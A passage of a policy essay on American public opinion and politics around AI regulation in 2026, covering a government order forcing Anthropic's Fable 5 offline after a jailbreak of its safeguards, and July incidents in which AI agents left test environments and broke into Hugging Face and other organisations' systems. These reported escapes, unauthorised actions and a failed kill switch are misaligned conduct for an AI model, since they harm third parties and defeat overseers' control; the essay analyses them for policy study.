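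Trust in government to regulate AI differs widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes an Ipsos survey of 30 countries from spring 2025. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The global average was 54%, and trust was 39% in Great Britain, 49% in Germany and 81% in Singapore. In a separate Pew survey that spring, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively". By either measure, an American president would start with less trust than most other leaders. Both surveys came before the disputes of 2026.

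Another result in the Stanford report seems to contradict the preference for safety. When Ipsos and Google asked people around the world to choose between advancing fields such as science and medicine through AI and protecting affected industries through regulation, 58% chose the advances and 41% chose protection. This wording makes innovation more attractive by linking it to medicine, and regulation less attractive by linking it to protecting industries.

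### Agreement that nobody has tested

Some of the agreement between Democrats and Republicans is probably real. It appears in surveys with different sponsors and methods, and most voters in both parties still favored oversight when the AI Policy Institute gave them reasons to oppose it. They also see similar risks, which gives them a reason to support similar policies.

Data centers are a harder test because they are a visible local issue, with jobs and electricity bills at stake. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% between its late winter and early summer surveys. It rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Opposition grew in both parties as AI became a more practical concern, even though the Republican president supported the industry. This suggests that a measure can affect people's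 lives without dividing them by party, as long as voters don't see it as a contest between their leaders.

But opinions about AI can change quickly. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, about four months apart, and many changed their answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, their answers scored 0.55 on data centers and 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country. Opinions about shutdown orders, which fewer people have had reason to consider, could be even less stable.

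An incident could change those opinions in either direction. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, where dramatic events have strongly affected public attitudes. Patient deaths caused by an AI system might persuade people in both parties to support a shutdown. A less visible incident, announced by a disliked president, might instead make a widely supported idea partisan, as happened with voting by mail in 2020.

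None of these surveys asked people whether they would give up an AI model they use if a named president ordered it based on evidence they couldn't check.

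## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline?

In June 2026, people in the United States and abroad lost access to Anthropic's AI model Fable 5 because the US administration ordered it offline, citing evidence the public couldn't check. The model was back within three weeks, and neither side pointed to anyone it had harmed. This was a mild test of a shutdown order, but politicians, companies and allied governments had to react to a real order instead of a pollster's hypothetical.

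### Launched on Tuesday, gone by Friday night

Anthropic released two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking.

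Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to senior officials.

*Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times account carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that officials phoned Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic asked what exactly the problem was, and the deadline passed. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license to offer either model abroad or to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company faced criminal and civil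 penalties if it disobeyed.

Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

A company that disputed the facts, and was already suing the government over something else, obeyed a written order in under seven hours, which is encouraging for anyone who plans to rely on such orders. The phone call alone had not been enough, since the company took the models offline only after Lutnick threatened penalties.

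Anthropic also had less to lose by complying than another company might. The two models were three days old, and Anthropic's older models kept running. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a long fight with the government unattractive. A company told to switch off the product that earns most of its money might go to court before complying.

### Was the model dangerous?

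David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his post as White House AI "czar", gave the fullest defense of the order. He said the jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a cyber weapon and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He also said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw, Tom's Hardware reports. A senior official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

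Officials were already suspicious of Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that they had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic replied that the case involved a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing a threat.

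Anthropic considered the jailbreak trivial, saying that the flaws Fable 5 had found were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic also said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies inside the Commerce Department itself had cleared the model days before launch, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

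Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow technical point. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, said they involved prompts for defensive work. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading. The broader worry, that a model this capable was too risky to release after someone had got past its safeguards once, is harder to judge. The government may also have known things it could not publish.

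Under questioning from a House committee in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for such assessments. But according to Anthropic, researchers at the center agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the fix.

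### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a license to export something. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible.

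Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful that using the model counts as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 type questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

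The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese companies of this. The Harvard essay counters that a skilled programmer can sometimes work out ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the rules don't treat sharing that program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

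Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a cyber weapon. But the letter restricted the models and never mentioned particular answers. It also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the ban to foreigners from every country. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

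Even if the order was legal, export control was an odd way to deal with a dangerous model. Brown asks in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* why a flaw that made Fable 5 too dangerous for any foreigner to use would be acceptable when Americans used it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that the order kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defense just when they were supposed to start. The ban on foreign employees could also have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from helping to fix the flaw.

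Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the problem to export law, which was designed to control things that cross borders. Anthropic's models stay on its servers, and only access to them crosses borders. A company that could tell American users from others would have left the model running for all Americans, including criminals.

The "is informed" letter came quickly partly because few people had to agree to it. Kessler told the committee that the letter didn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licenses. Skipping that step is useful in an emergency, but it also meant that no other department had formally endorsed the decision when people began to question it.

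### Customers and allies

The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports the clearest customer complaint, a lawsuit that Legion filed against the government on June 23. Legion is an American company that makes tools for lawyers and employs some Canadian software developers who work from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because competitors could get ahead while it waited. That was probably an exaggeration, since the model had existed for only three days before the order, but the lawsuit shows how quickly businesses build their work around a new model.

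Security teams had a stronger case, because many companies with access to Mythos were using it to find holes in their own systems before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the order shortened the time the companies had to prepare, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

On June 14, more than a hundred security and technology executives, including some from Google, Adobe and Zoom, signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. More than 170 had signed by the end of the week. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, thought the order unnecessary but expected that later models might justify similar restrictions.

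These were professionals with unusual needs. Ordinary users had barely begun to rely on Fable 5, and they still had Anthropic's earlier models. The lack of a visible public revolt therefore doesn't mean that people would quietly give up a model they had used every day for a year.

Allied governments took the order badly. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web reports. At that week's G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said his side would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access,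 raising global concerns* (2026).

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the June order to events in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary and Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programs. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programs did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everyone else. The June order likewise treated all foreigners as the risk.

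Some of the damage lasted. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. After a serious AI incident, the US government might need other governments to take down copies of a model on their territory, and they would remember how Washington had treated them in June.

### Opponents of regulation on both sides

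Sacks was an unlikely defender of the order, one of the most drastic steps an American government had taken against an AI company. The previous October, he had accused Anthropic of frightening people about AI to get regulations that suited it (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's position had shifted in the opposite direction. Days before the letter, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.

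Neither was necessarily a hypocrite. Sacks could argue that a security emergency is different from ordinary regulation, and Amodei had also asked for protection against political favoritism. But anyone predicting their reactions from their general views on regulation would have been wrong about both.

Many of the critics were people one might expect to side with the administration. Dean Ball, who had advised it on AI, called the order arbitrary and said it showed that officials no longer cared about their own program to promote AI exports, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) said the government had failed to follow the rule of law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the order "truly outrageous", though he acknowledged that it was tempting to think Anthropic had brought it on itself by inviting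 government controls.

Others, including Brown in the libertarian magazine Reason, said the order looked like payback for the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that reading on June 13 by posting that every passing day proved his department had been right to kick the company out. A White House official said the two disputes were unrelated.

The government's history with Anthropic made such denials hard to believe. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record the government submitted to justify its earlier actions against the company "slim".

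There is also evidence against the revenge theory. Amazon, not the Pentagon, had raised the alarm. White House and intelligence officials had been advancing a classified contract between Anthropic and the National Security Agency. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that in an Axios interview posted on June 19, one week after the order, Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly". In February he had called it a "radical left, woke company".

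Pure revenge therefore seems unlikely, but the old hostility probably made officials less patient and more willing to take a blunt measure. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might be for Anthropic to change its attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". If the shutdown ended that way, it would be hard to persuade a skeptical voter that there had been a technical emergency.

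The order quickly divided prominent people, but not neatly by party. Republicans heard nearly opposite messages about the same company from Hegseth one Saturday and Trump the following Friday. At the July hearing, Democrats such as Pramila Jayapal and Gregory Meeks criticized the use of private letters to govern, and Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Without clear cues from each party's leaders, voters had little reason to split by party.

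The administration's treatment of experts was more worrying, because it cast a technical adviser as a partisan. Within three days, by June 15, officials were using the label "radical Democrat" for a security researcher who had helped Anthropic assess Amazon's findings. The researcher had also helped the Defense Department set up a program that rewards people for reporting software flaws.

### How access came back

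The government lifted its restrictions in two steps:

| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to June 12 | The general public | A small group of trusted organizations |
| June 12 to June 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to June 30 | No customers | More than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| From July 1 | The general public, worldwide | The approved US organizations, with talks about adding others |

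The first step was another letter from Lutnick, who wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). This time he included foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, so the government no longer used nationality as the test for them.

The US government removed the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most powerful future models, alert them to serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

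Both sides could claim this ending proved them right. Officials had said a patch would resolve the dispute, and it did. Critics could answer that weaker models could already do what the patch prevented, so the government had mainly gained cooperation that the president's June 2 executive order had left voluntary. Kessler came close to admitting this in July, when he said companies now knew his bureau had tools to use against those that did not follow the order's voluntary process.

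The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That weakens the case that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic, although OpenAI apparently received a request, while Anthropic had been threatened with prosecution.

### What did the public think?

No pollster appears to have published a question about the order. The closest survey is *Export Control Toplines* (2026), which the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) conducted on June 18, while both models were offline. It asked 1,023 likely voters about other export controls, mostly on chips, and did not mention Anthropic or the order.

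In that survey, 66% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans said keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies should take priority over encouraging innovation. The parties differed more on specific bills. For example, 59% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans supported making companies in allied countries follow American rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Republicans might therefore have been more willing to accept an export control on Fable 5. But the order also kept the model from Britain and Canada, and the survey doesn't show what voters thought of withholding it from allies.

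Polls about the Pentagon dispute, such as ITIF's, can't substitute for a poll on the June order, because that dispute was over loosening Anthropic's limits rather than tightening them. Even a good poll on the June order would poorly predict opinion after a serious AI incident. No patients had died and no bank had failed, and support might have been much higher if the government had been able to point to victims.

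## Did the AI agent break-ins of July 2026 change opinion or law?

Less than a month after Fable 5 came back online, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic soon disclosed that three of its own models had entered other organizations' systems during security tests, as Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* recounts. The break-ins killed nobody, but many people who worry about AI had expected this sort of event to change minds.

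Over the next few months, Americans came to see AI as a more important political issue, though their opinions of the technology barely changed. Members of Congress introduced bills and companies signed a pledge, but Congress does not appear to have passed any AI safety law in response by early December.

### How an incident could lead to a law

People who put their hopes in a warning shot usually expect an incident to get the public's attention, that attention to turn into support for restrictions, and politicians to then pass proposals that somebody has already written.

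Political scientists have studied this sequence in other fields. John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that a major new policy usually needs a problem that officials take seriously, a workable proposal and a favorable political climate at the same time. He called the short period when all three are present a policy window. A disaster can make officials take a problem seriously overnight, but proposals take much longer to write, and the political climate depends heavily on who holds office.

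Thomas Birkland studied the disasters themselves, which he called focusing events. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and uncommon, does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible, hits a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. For example, Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months later.

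The July break-ins fit only part of Birkland's definition. They were sudden and unusual, and they suggested that worse could follow. But the victims were organizations that most people had never heard of, and there were no striking images of harm, like the pictures of oil-covered birds after a spill. The companies also knew about the problem before the public did.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay written before the break-ins, explains why an incident might matter especially for AI. Governments tend to react to harm instead of anticipating it, so requests to prevent a theoretical catastrophe rarely succeed. After an incident, advocates can ask officials to respond to an actual failure. The essay notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said he would support much stronger regulation if there were better evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

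The essay doesn't assume the response would be good, so it recommends preparing in advance. A reader who found it after the Hugging Face incident commented that the AI safety community had responded, but might have been in a better position if more people had read the essay beforehand.

Some pollsters also expected that voters wouldn't care about AI until there was a crisis. In a conversation The Argument published before July, its director of political data compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they hadn't shown how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened.

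### Why skeptics expect little

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares bases his argument on what governments did after COVID-19. In early 2021, he had urged people in the effective altruism movement to push for better policy on biological risks, partly as practice for AI. One goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily.

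By 2022, the campaign for better pandemic policy seemed to have achieved almost nothing. Soares thought it should have been easy to win, because governments fund many of the laboratories, only a few researchers have much at stake, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. AI companies have enormous economic interests behind them, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares therefore reasoned that if governments couldn't coordinate after COVID-19, they were unlikely to do so after an AI incident.

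Several readers thought Soares was generalizing too much from one example. One pointed out that governments had responded forcefully to September 11 and the Y2K bug, had paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons and had set up a system to track asteroids. Some of those efforts came before any disaster. The reader argued that a government is more likely to act when the harm is sudden, could affect decision-makers personally and can be met with a ready-made response.

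Another reader thought Soares had judged too soon, because campaigners often expect a major law to take six to ten years. The campaign to let Medicare negotiate drug prices, for example, took eight years and $100 million.

A defender of Soares answered that controlling advanced AI is harder than any of these problems, so a government would have to perform better than governments ever have. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a warning shot needs to achieve. A worldwide halt to training would require a nearly unprecedented political success, while a law that makes companies report incidents would require a fairly ordinary one.

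Soares's main example has also changed since 2022. In May 2025, President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This restricts the research, though it falls far short of a global ban. The suspension came five years after the pandemic began, from an administration that blames a Chinese laboratory for the virus. A warning can apparently change policy years later, and can do so because one party has adopted its own account of what happened.

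Climate change gives another reason to doubt that fear changes how people vote. In a 2021 climate survey of 10,000 young people in ten countries, more than half agreed that humanity was doomed, but Green parties did not sweep to power in Europe. Opinion on AI looked similar before July, when far more voters expected AI to cause human extinction than ranked it among their top issues.

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore doubts that people would recognize a warning shot. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, so this is not an argument against regulation. The essay imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients. Hospitals report the deaths separately, and the first explanations are a power outage and a bad software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

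Elmore thinks an incident works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognize it quickly and know what to do next, so campaigners have to do most of their work beforehand. If Elmore is right, we would expect the July break-ins to have had the most effect on people who were already worried about AI, and experts to have disagreed about what the break-ins meant.

### Experts who disagreed about the warning

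Experts argued about the break-ins. Both companies had relaxed their models' safeguards to test what the models could do, and the models broke into outside systems while trying to complete those tests. Security specialists told Axios that people had built the test environments badly. One called the incidents "preventable security mistakes", not an "autonomous rebellion".

More incidents followed in August. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had acted outside the limits of a test in 10 of 122 runs, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Seventeen of the 19 unauthorized actions came from Mythos 5. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had also entered another company's system after a testing error.

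Experts who spoke to Scientific American drew different lessons from the break-ins. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said that systems built to hack had done what people asked. She worried more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, was more alarmed by the agents themselves. Several developers had seen similar behavior even though they had billions of dollars at stake in preventing it.

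Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought people were lumping together different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected models to the internet by accident, and the British institute had given its agents access on purpose. Martin said the cases shared a lack of monitoring.

These interpretations support different laws. Better monitoring and clearer liability would address much of what Martin described, and he was wary of legislating after every incident. In an August 31 interview with Brangham and Norris, *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus wanted evolving industry standards, with criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm. If Hobbhahn is right that nobody knows how to remove the behavior, the case for restricting the models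 themselves is stronger. None of the four called for a shutdown order in these interviews.

Elmore's prediction held up fairly well, but the experts agreed on more than it might seem. Most of them thought the companies should have monitored their agents more closely, which an ordinary person could understand without having a view on whether AI will escape human control.

### Attention rose more than concern

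The best evidence on public opinion comes from pollsters who asked the same question before and after the July disclosures. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March poll by Quinnipiac University, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the September results. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers December 2025 to early October 2026.

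| What people said | Pollster | Before the disclosures | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | Quinnipiac | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| AI is one of the top five issues for the president and Congress | Navigator | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |
| They want more regulation of AI | Navigator | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |

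The largest change was in how important people considered AI. The share who put it among their top five priorities tripled in ten months, more growth than for any other issue Navigator tested. By October it was level with crime and taxes. But 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, so AI was still a secondary issue.

The timing of the increase doesn't clearly show that the July break-ins caused it. AI gained only 4 points as a priority between December and August, then another 5 in each of the next two months. If the first disclosures had shocked the public, much of the increase would probably have appeared in August. The public may have reacted more slowly, because new incidents kept AI in the news for weeks, and national television was still explaining the Hugging Face break-in on August 31.

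The Quinnipiac results show no increase in concern after the break-ins. The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good had already risen 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, and it stayed about the same through a summer of alarming news. However, the question was about people's daily lives, which a break-in at a technology company would hardly affect. Answers to a question about catastrophic risk might have changed more.

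In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. There is no earlier result to compare, so we can't tell from this one whether the break-ins changed anyone's mind. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents doing it. After two months of stories about agents acting on their own, most people still seemed to largely share Mitchell's view of the danger.

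Support for regulation rose by 6 points in Navigator's polls, but it may have been rising before July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed people between February 17 and March 20 and again between June 16 and July 19, just before the disclosures. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9%. That increase could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. If it was real, support rising at that pace would gain about 6 points in ten months, even without the break-ins.

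Polls on the speed of AI development are even less helpful. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, and in October, Scripps News reported 64%. Differences in wording and answer choices, if there were any, could easily explain a 7-point gap, so these polls don't show that the break-ins reassured people.

### Other reasons for the change

Some polls published after the disclosures were conducted before them. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), published on August 18, reported growing concern, but the Pew Research Center (2026) survey behind it ran from June 22 to 28, weeks before the news about Hugging Face. The survey also suggests a different reason for concern, since the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 61% in 2024 to 73%.

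Gallup (2026) and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The share had been 40% in 2023, so the increase returned it to about its earlier level. The survey was probably too early to capture much reaction to the break-ins, since Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported the result in late July.

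Several other things happened between the August and October polls. In September, AI industry leaders issued dire warnings about their own technology, and the president answered them on social media. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) links to a story about OpenAI pausing training after a model escaped containment and a kill switch failed. Congressional candidates were also campaigning for the November elections.

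The July incidents probably contributed to the rise in attention, because people giving later warnings could cite real events. No available poll can separate the incidents' effect from other causes. A pollster could have come closer by asking people in August whether they had heard of the break-ins, then comparing their other answers with those they gave in June. Annenberg's panel would have been ideal for this, because most of its members had already answered twice.

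### Did the parties move apart?

In a survey from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The same firm had found smaller partisan gaps in the spring, in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* and YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). Those results make it look as if the gap more than doubled over the summer. Adding the other polls makes that much less convincing:

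| Dates in 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| May | AI is developing too fast (YouGov) | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| June–July | The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
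| September | The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| October | Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 74% | 61% | 13 |

The size of the partisan gap seems to depend more on the question than on when it was asked. The gap was as large in Annenberg's first survey as in YouGov's September poll, and the latest poll in the table has one of the smaller gaps. Annenberg asked about the government's record, which gives Republicans a reason to defend a Republican administration. YouGov's September figures count only people who called the risks *very* serious, and Democrats and Republicans may share a worry but differ in how strongly they feel it.

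YouGov also repeated one question over a longer period. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This gap is the clearest sign of polarization in any of these polls, but it could have opened at any time in those three years. Many liberals may have grown more suspicious of AI after its leading companies became close to President Trump.

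The president may also have contributed to the wide gap in the September poll. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" just before the poll. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Republicans who followed either man's lead had a new reason to play down the risk.

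Those cues may have had some effect, but they didn't turn Republicans against regulation. In early October, 61% of Republicans told Navigator they wanted more regulation. By then President Trump had met with the companies and signed a safety agreement with them, so his supporters had heard him both dismiss the danger and promise to control it.

### Bills that nobody could agree on

Lawmakers responded quickly. By July 23, members of the House had unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a model shut down (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Democratic Representative Suhas Subramanyam tried to add language on containing AI systems to another bill, the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

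By mid-September, Congress had dozens of AI bills to choose from across both chambers, though some were meant to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One bill, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. As Kingdon would recommend, their proposal was ready when the July break-ins drew attention to the issue.

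Roll Call reported on September 15 that none of the safety bills had enough support to move forward. The broadest, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. It lost support among some Democrats and safety advocates because it would also block state laws on AI development for three years. A law passed after an incident won't necessarily be stricter than the rules it replaces.

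Democrats generally favored heavier AI regulation, but both parties were divided internally, according to *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026). Republican Senator Thom Tillis rejected the president's description of the issue as a hoax but wanted industry to take the lead. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the September recess until Congress had passed safeguards. Several Republican senators said their party's weekly policy lunch had hardly touched on AI regulation.

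The president's opposition was probably the biggest obstacle. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Without his support, Republican leaders had little reason to bring a bill to a vote weeks before an election, and supporters would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

By November 5, a technology coalition called Chamber of Progress was calling for the next Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Democrats take the majority in January, which might help a safety bill get a vote, but President Trump could still veto it.

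### A pledge from the companies

The administration's main response came on September 29, when the president announced an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document calls for four layers of checks, some by outside evaluators and an independent board, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The president called the accord "morally binding".

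The companies face no stated penalty if they break the accord. TechSpot adds that they can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". David Sacks, who was advising the president on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

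The accord matters because the president had called the issue a hoax only about two weeks earlier. He had since become convinced that the public wanted reassurance. The accord also vaguely mentions possible future laws or regulations. A voluntary promise can make a law more likely by giving legislators a text to work from, or less likely by making everyone feel that they have dealt with the problem.

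On the same day, the president ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He treats American leadership in AI as part of his legacy. An agent that can break into another company's systems is frightening but also impressive, and a government may decide that it needs to build such systems faster than China does. People who hope for a warning shot sometimes overlook this reaction.

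The administration apparently issued no shutdown order after the agents broke into other organizations in July, although in June it had forced Fable 5 offline because of a disputed jailbreak that had apparently harmed nobody. Blocking customers would have done little about the immediate problem, because OpenAI's agents had been running in internal tests. Even so, the government's response clearly depended on more than how serious an incident was.

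### Faster action in Europe

European regulators already had an AI law in place. Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing, in which case the investigations may fail.

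In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a weaker international agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. The United States and China did not sign.

### What is left of the theory

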